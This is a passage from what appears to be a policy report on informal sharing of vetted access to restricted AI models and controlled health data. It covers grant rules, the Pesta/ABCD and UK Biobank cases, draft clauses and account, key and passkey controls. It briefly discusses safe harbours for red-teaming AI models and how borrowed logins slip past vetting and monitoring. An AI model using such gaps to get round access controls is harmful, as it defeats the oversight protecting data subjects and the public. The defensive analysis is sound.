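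OpenAI does not say in its published answers about the grant whether a research assistant or co-author may use the credits. A grantee could reasonably assume that an assistant on the approved project may use them but doubt that a co-author at another university may. OpenAI could clarify this in one sentence. Until it does, a grantee should ask OpenAI before sharing the credits with anyone, and keep the reply.

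Another OpenAI scheme, which provides ChatGPT seats instead of API credits, has rules on sharing access. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* sets out the terms from 23 November 2026. An approved faculty member or postdoctoral researcher receives three free seats for up to twelve months and may give two to collaborators at the same or another academic institution. All three seats end on the same date, even if a collaborator joins late. The applicant must have published in an eligible field in the past three years. The listed fields include biology, computer science and physics but none of the social sciences. The University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* guide says that students can join by invitation but cannot apply themselves.

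This is a good model for a small grant because OpenAI checks one person, that person vouches for two others, and each collaborator signs in under their own address. The drawback is the small number of seats. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* launch announcement allowed up to four collaborators, but the limit is now two, so a professor with five students must leave out at least three.

Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists an October 2026 expansion of its AI for Science programme, with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups as partners. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the company's Defender Advantage Fund, which has $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. The fund is starting with a few large pilot grants, so a volunteer maintainer would probably benefit through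 a grantee rather than receive a grant directly.

OpenAI also offers grant-like access to a restricted model, GPT-Rosalind, through its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. Applicants, including academics, can request API access for projects such as disease surveillance and developing medical countermeasures. Sharing a key from this programme would matter much more than sharing a $1,000 credit.

### How small risks add up

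Even a careful provider should expect some sharing once it has admitted enough people. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a provider admits 40 organisations with 50 users each, which makes 2,000 people. Each of them has a 0.1% chance of passing access on in a given month, and each acts independently. The chance that nobody does so is 0.999 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or about 14%. The chance of at least one case is therefore

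1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%.

If the monthly chance per person is 0.01%, the result falls to about 18% a month, or about 91% over a year.

In the same calculation, limiting each organisation to 25 people cuts the total to 1,000 and the monthly chance at the higher rate from 86% to 63%. Keeping everyone but making each person ten times less likely to share cuts it from 86% to 18%. If slow approvals are the main reason people share, a provider that can add a legitimate colleague within a day may therefore achieve more than one that halves its user list.

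The assumption that people decide independently whether to share access is doubtful. People in one lab have the same supervisor and deadlines, and they copy each other's habits. If the head of a lab treats the login as common property, everyone there probably will. A conference deadline can also tempt people in many labs to share access during the same week.

At the other extreme, suppose that in a given month either everyone in an organisation shares access or no one does, and that each organisation has a 0.1% chance of sharing. The expected number of people who share is still two a month, but the chance of any case at all is now 1 − 0.999^40, or about 4%, and each case involves 50 people. Real behaviour presumably lies between these extremes.

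If sharing clusters within labs, a provider that finds one borrowed login should ask how the whole lab handles access, preferably without punishing those who answer honestly. If people act independently, the case reveals little about the borrower's colleagues. Clustering also makes a long period without cases less reassuring, because a typical month has none even when an occasional month has dozens.

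### Who gets left out

Vetting tends to favour large firms and well-known laboratories because they have registration documents, security staff and a public record, and the provider has often already heard of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* lists early users such as Amgen, Moderna, Novo Nordisk and NVIDIA. It also lists the Allen Institute and the pharmacy school at the University of California, San Francisco, which are both well known. In cybersecurity, Axios argues in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools, and that access to models has become a competitive advantage alongside talent and data.

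Refused applicants may struggle to learn why. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity verification for Daybreak or give details of the checks behind it. Anthropic publishes general grounds for refusal, including the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel an organisation to hand over access. It lets applicants try again after seven days, but an honest researcher in a country where that risk is high can do little to change the answer.

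Providers have reduced this problem since the spring. Independent researchers, volunteer maintainers and bug hunters can now apply for the CVP's Defense tier. Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though it acknowledges that high demand is slowing reviews. Starting with large organisations also makes sense, because a fix to a major operating system protects far more people than a fix to a small company's website. The objection is stronger for research than for defence, since an unknown scientist may have the better idea.

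Exclusion also seems likely to push people towards borrowed access. A doctoral student who cannot apply, and whose supervisor has no seats left, can wait or use a friend's login. This argument rests on incentives and doesn't establish how many students choose the login. A provider can test it with little effort by recording how many applicants it turns away because of their status, such as being a student, and offering some of them supervised seats.

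Researchers who test the models themselves also risk having their work mistaken for misuse. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' terms and account suspensions discourage good-faith safety research, and that the companies' own access programmes are a poor substitute because the companies choose who takes part. They proposed two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect those researchers from losing their accounts, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for them, or by giving them a fair appeal.

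Longpre and a wider group developed the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), borrowing from software security. They called for standard reports of flaws in AI systems, programmes that accept such reports and protect the people who send them, and a shared way to send each report to every company it affects.

OpenAI's published answer to grantees is that researchers must still follow its usage policy, but anyone who believes that safety research led to a mistaken suspension can appeal. This is only a partial solution, because researchers have no assurance beforehand that they won't be suspended. A provider can fairly reply that it often cannot distinguish a good-faith test from an attack from the prompts alone, and that attackers would claim any blanket immunity. Advance registration would address much of that concern. The CVP and Daybreak give advance permission to use a model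 to test other software, but this is not permission to test the model's own safeguards.

Having universities vouch for researchers would suit borrowed access particularly well, because a university can tell a visiting student from a stranger and could give the student a named account. The university would also have to answer for that student and respond quickly. Lavinda went 18 days with only an automated ticket, which suggests that some universities would need to appoint someone to do this before a provider could rely on them.

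## Writing rules on sharing with collaborators

A professor with approved access might want help from a doctoral student, a paid assistant, a contractor who cleans data and a co-author at another university. If the rules only forbid sharing with "third parties", the professor cannot tell which of these people count. A usable rule must specify who is approved, who may add people and how quickly they can do so, whether users may share outputs with outsiders, what happens when the project ends, and who is liable if something goes wrong.

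Two agreements for AI models and two for health data answer these questions quite differently.

### Who counts as approved

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, in its August 2026 wording, binds organisations that join the cyber programme now called Daybreak. A customer may give access only to "its own personnel", and only to those with a valid need. Employees clearly qualify, but the addendum doesn't define "personnel", so it is unclear whether a contractor or an unpaid student does. The customer may not give third parties its approved credentials, or provide or sell them the model's capabilities, without OpenAI's "express prior written consent". The wording leaves unclear whether consent could ever permit sharing a credential. The addendum sets no procedure for requesting consent and no deadline for an answer.

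The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) releases controlled-access research data only to approved applicants under a signed agreement. Under the agreement NIH has used since January 2025, a principal investigator's approval extends to any trainee, employee or contractor working on the project "under the direct oversight" of the investigator or other named senior staff, so a new doctoral student in the lab needs no separate application. Adding a colleague at the same institution whom the investigator doesn't supervise requires an amendment, and a collaborator at another institution must file a separate request for the same project. Once both collaborators have approval, they may send each other the data securely.

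That separate request can be a serious obstacle, because NIH accepts requests only from permanent, senior researchers. A postdoctoral researcher at another university can't apply and must persuade a senior colleague there to take responsibility for the project.

Google DeepMind's terms for sharing AlphaFold 3's weights seem to conflict. The request form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, forbids sharing the weights "except sharing these within your organization", which seems to allow sharing with a labmate. But the form also allows people to use the weights only if "received directly from Google". Boston University concludes that everyone who runs AlphaFold 3 on its computing cluster must request and download a personal copy, and the University of Hong Kong's *AlphaFold 3* guide has the same requirement. This strict reading adds only a short wait, since Google DeepMind aims to answer requests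 within two or three business days.

UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, has the most sweeping ban of the four. Under its *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022), an institution may not "share, sub-license, disclose, transfer, sell, gift or supply" the data to anyone unauthorised. As an exception, the institution may hire an outside firm for a discrete piece of computing or analysis without asking UK Biobank first. It must check the firm's record on data security, sign a contract before sending any data, send only what the task needs, and name the firm in its annual report. UK Biobank gives Cambridge Analytica, notorious for its use of Facebook users' data, as an example of a firm that would fail the check.

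The exception lets work start immediately, though UK Biobank may not learn of the firm for up to a year. It also excludes scientific collaborators, so an institution can't give a co-author access by calling them a contractor.

Universities may add their own steps. Stony Brook University's *Working with NIH Controlled-Access Data* asks researchers to contact a university office before giving access to students or trainees, even though NIH's agreement may already cover them. This check may catch mistakes, but a university that requires it should tell researchers how long it takes.

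### Outputs, end dates and liability

Google DeepMind allows people to publish, share and adapt AlphaFold 3's predictions if they pass on the terms of use, which bar commercial use and training similar models. NIH encourages researchers to publish their findings widely but restricts "data derivatives" as tightly as the original data. These derivatives include datasets in which researchers have estimated missing genetic information. UK Biobank likewise allows researchers to publish findings but not data on individual participants.

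OpenAI's cyber addendum has no separate rule on outputs. An employee who runs a friend's prompts every evening keeps the credentials private but arguably still shares the model's capabilities. A clearer rule would let an approved project share its results but forbid its members from running requests for other projects.

NIH grants access for one year, after which the investigator must renew it or close the project. An investigator who changes university must close the project before moving and apply again from the new university. UK Biobank's agreement ends on the project's completion date, and researchers can pay to extend it. OpenAI sets no end date in the addendum, though customers must report material changes to what they wrote on the application form. A customer could easily forget that finishing a project is such a change.

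OpenAI requires an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses. Suppose an employee lends a login and the borrower uses it to break into a company's network. If the company sues OpenAI, the employee's organisation must pay OpenAI's damages and legal costs, and the usual limits on the organisation's liability do not apply. UK Biobank normally caps an institution's liability at the project's access fees, but lifts the cap for unauthorised sharing. NIH requires no indemnity and relies on its power to cut off access.

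Unlimited liability gives an institution a strong reason to supervise its people, but also a reason to keep quiet about breaches, and these agreements depend on institutions reporting themselves. OpenAI wants to hear of suspected unauthorised use immediately, and UK Biobank within 24 hours, including near misses. NIH also allows 24 hours, and expects a detailed written report within three further business days. A lab manager who discovers a shared login must therefore report something that could cost the employer a great deal. A provider could ease this conflict by promising not to punish honest mistakes that people report promptly. It should keep its full powers against deliberate sharing, because otherwise people could share access on purpose and avoid punishment by reporting it soon afterwards.

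### The ABCD data

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has followed more than 11,000 American children since 2015, collecting brain scans, test results and DNA. NIH makes the data available to qualified researchers with names and other direct identifiers removed. Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, obtained the data and shared them with someone NIH had not approved. A New York Times investigation, *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), made this public on 24 January 2026.

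The case began with a different dataset, on about 9,500 children in Philadelphia. In March 2018 Pesta met John Fuerst, a graduate student from North Carolina, and they discussed how to get data for a project on race and intelligence. Fuerst wrote in an email that proposing to study sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to do it. Pesta applied on that basis in April, and NIH approved the request. He made two more requests that year. One mentioned intelligence, and he later cited that request in his defence.

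Pesta and Fuerst analysed the data on a computer in Pesta's home. Without NIH's permission, Pesta also uploaded some of the data to a server in the Netherlands to predict the children's skin colour. On 30 August 2019 Pesta, Fuerst, Jordan Lasker and Emil Kirkegaard published a paper arguing that genes probably explained part of the gap in test scores between Black and white Americans. Other scientists criticised it for discounting other explanations. The authors' only information on the families' social and economic position was the parents' education.

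Scientists at other universities read the paper and complained, and on 19 September 2019 NIH ordered Pesta to stop work. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ* (2025), NIH also asked who else had used the data. Pesta replied that NIH had told Fuerst he "did not need an application" because he was Pesta's research assistant. If that is accurate, an unclear rule about assistants helped an outsider get access to the data.

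About a year later, with its investigation still open, NIH approved Pesta's request for the ABCD data. McIntire asked why, and NIH did not answer.

On 27 May 2021 NIH found three violations involving the Philadelphia data: research outside the approved proposal, the upload to the Dutch server and the failure to report the paper. It barred Pesta for three years from requesting data or using data under anyone else's approval, the heaviest penalty it had ever imposed on an investigator. In August it rejected his appeal and cited further violations, because Fuerst apparently still had data and refused to destroy them. Cleveland State reprimanded Pesta in June 2021 and dismissed him in February 2022. He sued, arguing that the university had punished him for his views, and lost his appeal in the Sixth Circuit on 4 November 2025. Pesta denies misleading NIH and defends his research.

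The ban, the dismissal and the lawsuit all arose from the Philadelphia data. The response to the ABCD misuse came later and is less well documented. *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*, by the ABCD Study's scientists, states that Pesta gave NIH misleading information to get the data, used them for purposes outside his application and shared them with an unauthorised person. It adds that NIH has barred him from the ABCD data and from other studies' data.

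The ABCD Study's scientists dispute part of the newspaper's account. McIntire reported that the researchers had used the children's data to produce at least 16 papers, and the scientists replied that Pesta had published no articles using ABCD data. Both accounts could be correct, because McIntire attributed the papers to the group rather than to Pesta alone, and the scientists acknowledge that the person who received the data from him went on to post material on preprint sites and in fringe outlets. The disagreement matters much more for judging Pesta than for judging the control, since the data reached an unapproved person either way.

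The two sides also disagree about whether the data were kept safe. In its answers to families, the ABCD Study describes the episode as improper sharing, access and analysis, but says there was no breach of confidentiality because nobody released names or addresses. Its scientists reported the problem to NIH and journal editors but did not publicise it, partly because they didn't want to amplify the claims. Parents who spoke to McIntire said the study should have told them. A written rule can prevent this argument by requiring people to report any unauthorised sharing, whether or not it identifies anyone, and by stating who must be told.

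### What a signature can do

Pesta's signed agreement made it much easier to hold him responsible. NIH could cite the terms he had broken, the university could rely on NIH's findings, and the judges could separate his misconduct from his opinions. Without written terms, each would have had to argue about what an honest researcher should have known.

But outsiders noticed the misuse through the group's published results, not through the agreement, and some misuse never leads to a publication. Kirkegaard had suggested in an email that unpublished analyses would still be useful for privately confirming the group's beliefs. Pesta's promise to destroy the Philadelphia data also did not guarantee that no copies remained. He told the university he had destroyed the data but could not say whether Fuerst had made a copy.

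McIntire found 63 incidents since 2007 in which NIH data went to the wrong people, was used for unapproved purposes or became vulnerable to theft. NIH approved more than 92,000 requests in that time, or about 1,460 for each known incident. The count includes only incidents that came to NIH's attention, and federal auditors have warned that NIH may be missing violations that researchers don't report.

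Lauren Hammer Breslow and Vanessa Smith write in the Petrie-Flom Center's *It's Time to Safeguard Genomic Data* that "good-faith compliance is not a security strategy." They want the holders of genetic data to verify applicants' identities, audit users, make copying harder and impose consequences for misuse. An audit might well have found the data on Pesta's home computer, but it could not have proved that no other copy existed.

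### NIH's new rules and their cost

NIH now requires people who want ABCD data to complete training in responsible use and pass a test. This should help researchers who don't know the rules. It would probably not have stopped Pesta, whose problem was not a lack of training. NIH also excludes people who have misused data before, but that would have kept him out only if NIH had counted a case still under investigation.

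In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy, the Controlled-Access Data Policy, which would cover all the human data its funding produces. Researchers would have to protect eleven types of data, including genomic data, personal health data, individual clinical trial results and images of the face or head. They could share these openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement allowed it.

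Any repository sharing the protected data would have to review requests in advance, authenticate the people making them, restrict sharing with designated countries of concern and meet a recognised security standard. Registration alone would no longer count as controlled access. The proposal would also limit NIH's separate genomic data policy to human data and apply it to any study with data from at least 100 people.

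The comment period closed on 18 March 2026, and NIH published its *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) in April. By early December, NIH did not appear to have issued a final policy.

The draft does little to address informal sharing. It leaves the rules on collaborators in the existing agreement, and its minimum standards do not require repositories to check what users do after approval. It would also put more data behind an application, giving colleagues more occasions to ask for a copy.

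Tighter security has already disrupted researchers' work. *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (Michelman, 2026) describes the case of Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville who planned to use only brain scans and questionnaires from the ABCD Study. New rules meant to protect the study's genomic data also covered the rest of its data, and his university had no servers that met the standard. His group lost access for two months before finding a limited, temporary workaround.

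### Colleagues from abroad

Under US export law, helping a labmate can count as an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". Letting the person read a document or explaining its contents can be enough. A licence is needed only if sending the same thing to that country would require one. US citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose, and published information is exempt.

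The law on model weights is in an odd state. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a control, numbered 4E091, on the weights of the most advanced models (Faegre Drinker, 2025). It applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and exempted weights that anyone could download. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also warned cloud companies about training such models for customers based outside a list of favoured countries, because the weights would probably end up abroad.

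In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later it had not taken the formal steps to do so. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury advises companies to keep checking whether their exports of model weights fall under the rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

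As of that May 2026 decision, a control on some closed models' weights was formally in place, but Commerce had told its staff not to enforce it. Giving a foreign colleague in a US lab a copy of such weights could fall under the control as a deemed export, unless an exemption applies. Most university labs will never hold such weights, but any lab that does should ask its export-control office before anyone copies them.

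Lending a login is less of a problem under this rule because the weights stay with the provider, although the model's answers could contain other controlled technology. The government can also restrict a particular model directly, as it did with Mythos 5. A sensible sharing rule identifies the few items for which nationality matters and otherwise places no extra requirements on foreign colleagues, since sending every foreign student to a lawyer would delay a lot of harmless work.

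### A clause for adding a colleague

A provider of a hosted model could adapt the following clause:

> An approved user may ask to add a colleague to the approved project by giving the provider the colleague's name, institution, task and end date. Students, assistants, contractors and co-authors at other institutions all qualify. The provider will answer within two business days. If the approved user supervises the colleague at the same institution, the institution may confirm the colleague's identity and open a named account at once, though the provider may close it later. Colleagues must use their own accounts and may not add anyone else. The project may share its results unless the approval forbids it, but nobody may run requests for another project. Access ends on the end date or within one business day of the colleague leaving the project, whichever is sooner. Each institution must confirm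 its own staff and students, and is liable for the people it confirms. Anyone who discovers unapproved sharing must report it within 24 hours. The provider will not suspend people for honest mistakes that they report in time. This clause does not permit anyone to copy model weights or controlled-access data, or to give a colleague access that export law forbids.

Two business days is ambitious but realistic, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic already aim for about that on some applications. For the most dangerous capabilities, a provider could reasonably take longer and remove the option to start immediately.

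The clause depends on a current list of names, as some existing rules do. The US National Institute of Mental Health lets researchers share data from its archive with colleagues listed on an unexpired certification. The deadline for closing accounts comes from OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures*, which require suppliers to keep an accurate list of everyone with access to OpenAI's systems and to revoke credentials within one business day when someone transfers or leaves. Since OpenAI sets this deadline for its suppliers, it would have little reason to call it unreasonable for its customers.

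The institution's confirmation is the weak point, since a careless administrator could approve anyone a professor names. Pesta could still have asked to add Fuerst as his assistant under this clause. But Cleveland State would have had to confirm that Fuerst was affiliated with it before he got an account, and his name would have been on record from the start. If he wasn't, his own university would have had to vouch for him.

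The clause is meant for the professor with four helpers, who would rather follow the rules. People who intend to hide a colleague's access won't use it.

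## Issuing accounts and keys

A professor who wants to follow the rules may still share a login with a student, because that takes a minute and a new account can take weeks. Sharing also saves money when a provider charges by the seat. A lab whose six members each need the model for an hour a week would pay six times as much for separate accounts as for a shared one, for the same amount of use. Colleagues on a group project may also share one person's account because it is the easiest place to keep their prompts and results together.

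People also share access through automated jobs. A program that runs overnight can't sign in like a person, so somebody gives it their own API key. Everyone who later maintains the program can read the key and use it for other things.

Most people who share access aren't trying to deceive the provider, and the provider can often remove their reason for sharing. It can charge for use instead of seats, give a group a common workspace in which each member has an account, and issue keys to programs. Stricter logins alone don't solve the problem for a lab that has six people and the budget for one seat.

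### What a shared login destroys

Suppose a professor, a postdoc and a visiting student all use the professor's account, and one of them asks a biology model for something alarming. The audit log, an automatic record of which account did what and when, would normally point to one person, but here it could be any of the three. The provider doesn't know the account is shared, so it will suspect the professor, who may be innocent but can't prove it. Sharing also gives a guilty account holder an excuse, because they can blame a borrower even if nobody borrowed the account.

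When a professor, a postdoc and a visitor share one account, the provider can't cut off one of them without cutting off the others. The professor could change the password when the visitor leaves, but would then have to give the new one to the postdoc and update every device that uses it, which is easy to put off in a busy lab.

Sharing an account also makes automatic monitoring less effective. A sudden change in an account's hours of use or subjects can suggest that a stranger has taken it over. But an account with three users already has irregular hours and mixed subjects, so a stranger's use hardly changes the pattern.

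### The UK Biobank listings

UK Biobank tried to avoid shared access by giving each researcher an account. Researchers analyse its health and genetic data on the Research Analysis Platform, a hosted environment run by the US company DNAnexus. According to DNAnexus' *Frequently Asked Questions*, only researchers named on an approved application can sign up, and each must link their platform account to their own UK Biobank registration. UK Biobank also checks each person's affiliation, screens them against sanctions lists and makes them complete training.

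On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was offering its participants' data for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. In June UK Biobank (2026) published its Oversight Committee's report on the incident.

Over the next few days staff looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants. These records contained health information but no names, addresses or NHS numbers. One seller advertised data on all 500,000 participants.

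To trace the data, UK Biobank staff approached one seller as a possible buyer and received screenshots. A second listing included a screenshot, and a contractor that monitors the internet for UK Biobank obtained an extract from the third seller. Staff compared these samples with records of what UK Biobank had supplied to whom. In the second case, they matched the coded identifiers used in place of participants' names and learned which project had received the data, but they still had to ask the project's principal investigator who had taken it.

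The first listing led to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. Its investigator replied that a postgraduate researcher not registered on the project had admitted exporting the data with a registered colleague's credentials and offering it for sale. The third led to Tongji Hospital, where the investigator described a similar case involving a temporary employee who had got in through a registered researcher's account.

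The identifiers in the second listing's screenshot came from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The Chao-Yang investigator got details of the dataset from the seller and told UK Biobank that it was not the one the project had received. UK Biobank examined a copy and found that it had supplied that dataset to a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. When the committee reported in June, nobody had explained how the Chao-Yang identifiers came to be in the listing, and there was no evidence for or against the use of a borrowed account.

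### What UK Biobank could not verify

Both explanations involving borrowed logins come from the hospitals. The committee acknowledges that it relied heavily on what institutions and investigators told it and had little opportunity to check. This also applies to the assurances that followed, including Tongji's that it had inspected the temporary employee's storage devices and found no other UK Biobank data. The committee also doesn't know who the sellers were, what they wanted or who stood to gain. A hospital facing a ban has some reason to say that an unregistered junior acted alone, but nothing in the committee's findings suggests that either hospital invented its explanation.

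The committee doesn't state whether the registered colleagues agreed to let anyone use their accounts. If they agreed, these were cases of informal sharing between colleagues that ended very badly. If the student and the temporary employee took the credentials without asking, these were insider thefts, and a rule against lending would have made no difference.

Logs may not show who used an account. UK Biobank has obtained archived logs going back to mid-2024 and begun a long review, but warns that the logs may be incomplete. Even a complete log might show only that the registered colleague's account was active.

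### How the controls failed

UK Biobank did not detect the listings through its own monitoring. It had several controls for spotting exposed data, and a contractor was already searching the open internet and the dark web on its behalf. An independent risk expert who advised the committee concluded that UK Biobank might never have learned of the sale without the email. DNAnexus reports suspicious activity on the platform, including unusual downloads, but only after it has happened.

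Earlier alerts from DNAnexus had led to multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. This helps against a stranger who has stolen a password, but does little to stop an account holder from sharing access with a colleague, because the holder can supply the second proof too. UK Biobank also requires each institution to confirm every year that everyone with access is correctly registered, but an institution can't report someone who borrows an account without its knowledge.

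The exports exposed a separate weakness. The platform had blocked downloads of the original data files since August 2024, but researchers could still export their results. UK Biobank had no system for checking whether those results contained individual records, and relied on training and rules instead. A vetted but dishonest researcher could have used that gap without borrowing anyone else's access.

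### The response

By 17 April UK Biobank had written to three institutions and notified the UK's data protection regulator. It told the government on 20 April. Alibaba then removed the listings and set up automatic searches for new ones. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. The full board heard about the incident only on 21 April, a week after the email.

On 23 April, at the government's request, UK Biobank suspended the platform for everyone. This stopped running analyses, and UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them. A minister informed Parliament the same day and promised new guidance on controlling data from research studies (UK Government, *Oral statement to Parliament*, 2026). UK Biobank began emailing participants on 28 April and sent the last letters on 7 May. Many participants had already heard from the news, which the committee identifies as the main cause of their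 dissatisfaction. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 people UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

UK Biobank banned the Second Xiangya and Tongji hospitals and moved to close their other projects. It also banned the two hospitals connected with the second listing before anyone had established what happened, though it may revisit that decision when the investigation ends. Banning a whole hospital gives its managers a strong reason to supervise accounts, but it also punishes researchers there who never shared anything.

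The committee made nine recommendations, which the board accepted. UK Biobank should:

1. Tell a standing committee of the board about any incident within 24 hours.
2. Seek contact details for all participants and be able to reach them all on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of the security of its data and systems.
4. Review the whole process of granting and overseeing access, including monitoring and tougher penalties.
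5. Set up a dedicated security team to look for misuse and exposed data.
6. Remove earlier downloads from researchers' own computers as far as possible, and audit the deletions.
7. Stop participants' records from leaving the platform by checking files on the way out.
8. Work with other research resources to commission research on whether someone could re-identify participants.
9. Review how much risk of data exposure or loss the board will accept.

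The committee expects the output checks in the seventh recommendation to make a repeat of the incident impossible. The checks should make exporting records much harder, but an unregistered student could still borrow a login and study the records on the platform. The fourth and fifth recommendations could address that, depending on what the review proposes and what the new team looks for. None of the nine recommendations specifically requires UK Biobank to find out whether the person using an account is its owner.

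### Whether the platform has reopened

When UK Biobank closed the platform, it told researchers to expect access again in early May. Some soon complained of threatened thesis deadlines, missed conference submissions and paid time they couldn't use.

In July the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) set out how organisations should make genomic data available to approved users. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) notes that the guidance centres on the "Five Safes", a framework covering data, projects, people, settings and outputs. UK Biobank already followed that framework. For its "safe people" check it vetted every researcher, but anyone who borrows a researcher's login avoids that vetting.

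UK Biobank next aimed to reopen the platform in September. In the notice *UKB-RAP*, its chief executive, Collins (2026), announced a phased return with no downloads at first. A manual check of results would follow later in the year and an automated one by early 2027. Every project would get six extra months. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* listed three conditions: outside experts had to vouch for the platform's security, the public bodies that supply health records had to approve, and each project and institution had to be up to date with its training, reports and deletions.

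The platform did not reopen in September. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security firm had confirmed the platform met its requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health-data bodies, the Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026) reported three weeks later. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for an event on 16 December, refers to "the dataset reopening" and advertises an update on the stages. It is unclear whether any researcher had regained access by early December. If none had, the closure had by then lasted more than seven months, longer than the extension meant to make up for it. UK Biobank had also stopped taking applications for new projects and hoped to resume them in late 2026.

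Better accounts alone would not have prevented this long closure, because the missing output check affected every user. But if UK Biobank had known which accounts were involved, it could at least have closed them within hours.

### Named accounts and single sign-on

A provider should start by giving each person a named account and refusing shared addresses such as "lab@". In the UK Biobank case, named accounts didn't stop people from using a colleague's login, but investigators could start their inquiries with a short list of registered users.

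Named accounts work best when getting a new one is nearly as easy as borrowing a colleague's. If a visiting student needs two more days of access, an institution could open a guest account that expires after a week, has a low usage limit and names the student's supervisor. The provider then has a record of the student, and nobody has to remember to close the account.

With single sign-on, people log in through their institution's own login page, and the institution confirms to the provider that they are current members. Closing someone's main account normally blocks new sign-ins to the model as well. People are probably also less willing to lend this password than one for a single research tool, because it may open their email and payslips too.

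Single sign-on has two drawbacks. First, a thief who gets the password can reach more systems, so the institution needs a second proof of identity. Second, visitors and outside co-authors may have no account at the institution. If a university takes a month to create one, single sign-on will encourage the borrowing it was meant to prevent, and a visiting student will borrow a professor's whole university login rather than just an AI account.

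### Separate keys

Programs need their own keys. If four people and three automated jobs in a lab share one API key and it turns up in a public folder, the lab has to cancel it and interrupt all seven. With separate keys, the lab can cancel the exposed one and leave the other six working. It can also see which job made an odd request. Each program's key should have a named human owner, since otherwise nobody will know whether it is still in use.

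Separate keys also let a provider limit what a borrower gets. OpenAI attaches Daybreak's special cyber access to particular projects in a customer's API account. An owner of the organisation's account must switch it on, and it never applies to the default project. A lab can therefore use a key with ordinary safeguards for everyday work, and a colleague who borrows that key doesn't get the special access.

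For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires the customer's network address to be on an approved list. This should stop an outsider from using a stolen key, but it will rarely stop a colleague in the next office, who is already on the approved network.

### Expiry and spending limits

An expiry date limits the damage from a key that somebody has lent, lost or forgotten. A key that leaks at a random point in its life has, on average, half its life left, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and three and a half days for a seven-day key. A key issued for a two-day loan stops working when the loan ends.

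A short-lived key that expires on the fifth night of a six-night experiment can waste the whole run, and a researcher who loses a run this way will ask for keys that never expire. For programs, it is better to have a system automatically fetch new short-lived keys while the project remains approved. People can be given access for longer periods, with a reminder a week before it expires.

A spending limit caps the bill but not the harm someone can do with the key. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack with Claude Opus costs about $85, so a monthly limit of $500 would cover five. Limits are still easy to set and can reveal sharing. If a student's job normally costs $40 a month and hits its limit on the third day, somebody should check whether anyone else has the key or the program has a bug.

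### Passkeys

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of linked numbers. The user's device keeps one number secret, and the provider stores the other, which is public. At sign-in the provider sends a new random message, the device signs it with the secret number, and the provider checks the signature with the public number. The secret number never leaves the device during this exchange, so a fake login page can't capture it. An attacker who records a signature can't reuse it, because the next message will be different.

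Many people keep passkeys in a phone or password manager that copies them to their other devices for convenience. To prevent copying, a hardware security key keeps the secret number on a small physical device designed never to release it.

In July 2026 Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that OpenAI's hardware-key rule for individuals in Daybreak would start on 1 September, and that members who didn't comply would return to ordinary model access. OpenAI's later guidance gives existing individual users until 1 October, which appears to be a one-month extension. A passkey on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager doesn't satisfy the rule. OpenAI also checks the hardware key's model when the user registers it, and rejects two models by name.

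The rule doesn't cover organisations, which go through a separate process. An employee whose company holds the approval depends on whatever the company and OpenAI have arranged. Larger companies may well have equally good protection, but the published rule doesn't guarantee it.

Biometric Update distinguishes the check that links a real person to an account from the passkey that protects the account afterwards. Neither identifies who is using the account once a session has begun. If an account holder signs in with a hardware key and then lets a student use the computer, OpenAI receives a valid signature from the right device, followed by the student's requests. A key that reads fingerprints has the same limitation, because the holder can provide the fingerprint and then let the student take over.

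Hardware keys make lending access less convenient, because the owner can't use a key while a colleague has it. With a password, the owner can tell any number of people and may forget having done so. Spare keys weaken this effect. OpenAI requires two secure sign-in methods and accepts a backup hardware key as the second, so a lab should know who has the spare.

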